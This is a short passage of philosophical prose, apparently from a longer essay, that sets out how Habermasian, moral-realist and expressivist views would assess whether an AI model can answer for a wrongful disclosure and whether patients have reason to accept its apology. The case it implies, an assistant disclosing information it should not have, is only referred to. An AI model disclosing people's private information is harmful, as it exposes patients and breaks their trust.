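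Habermas would ask whether the assistant could change its mind for a good reason and resist a bad one, which researchers can partly test. He would also ask whether those affected had reason to accept it as a participant, which they would have to discuss. Realists would need evidence that the assistant responds to what makes disclosure wrong, and an argument about whether responding in that way requires experience. For an expressivist, even if we knew everything about the assistant, we would still have to decide whether to hold it to its word. Patients would have a stake in that decision because they would be asked to accept its apology.
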